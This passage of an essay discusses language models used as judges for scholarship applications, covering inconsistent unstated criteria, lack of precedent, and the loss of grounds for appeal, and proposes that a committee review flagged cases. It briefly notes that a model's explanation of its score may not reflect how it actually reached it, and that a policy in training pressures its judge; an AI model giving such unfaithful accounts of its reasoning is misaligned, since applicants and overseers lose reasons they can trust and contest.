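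Scoring also becomes less consistent. The two judges without a rubric that disagreed sharply about the science answers were evidently applying different unstated criteria. A fund that replaced one such judge with another would change its standards without editing the prompt, and applicants in consecutive years could get different results although nobody had decided to treat them differently. Courts limit this problem with precedent, since each decision makes a standard more definite for the next case. A language model that scores every application separately has no precedents to follow unless the fund puts earlier decisions in the prompt.

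The loss of grounds for appeal is the most serious of the three for people whose prospects depend on a score. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, implied terms also protect the person doing the work. She can expect a duty to avoid breaking things, but not a duty to finish the job if her employer locks her out. Both sides know in advance that a neutral process will fill any gap, and both can reason about the likely result. Knowledge of social norms is only part of what makes this arrangement work, and a language model acting as judge provides none of the rest. (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether machines will need special legal institutions to resolve ambiguities for them.)

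An applicant rejected under a published criterion can show that the fund overlooked her twenty hours of work. If she was rejected because a model scored someone else higher, she can only insist that she deserved better. The fund could ask the model to explain its score, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it.

An AI policy in training doesn't need an appeal, but it puts the most pressure on the judge. Scholarship applicants put less pressure on it and have a much stronger claim to be given reasons. The fund could ask the model to flag applications that the published formula seems to misjudge, and a committee member would then decide and record why. If illness in the last year of school kept coming up, the committee could add it to the published criteria for the following year.
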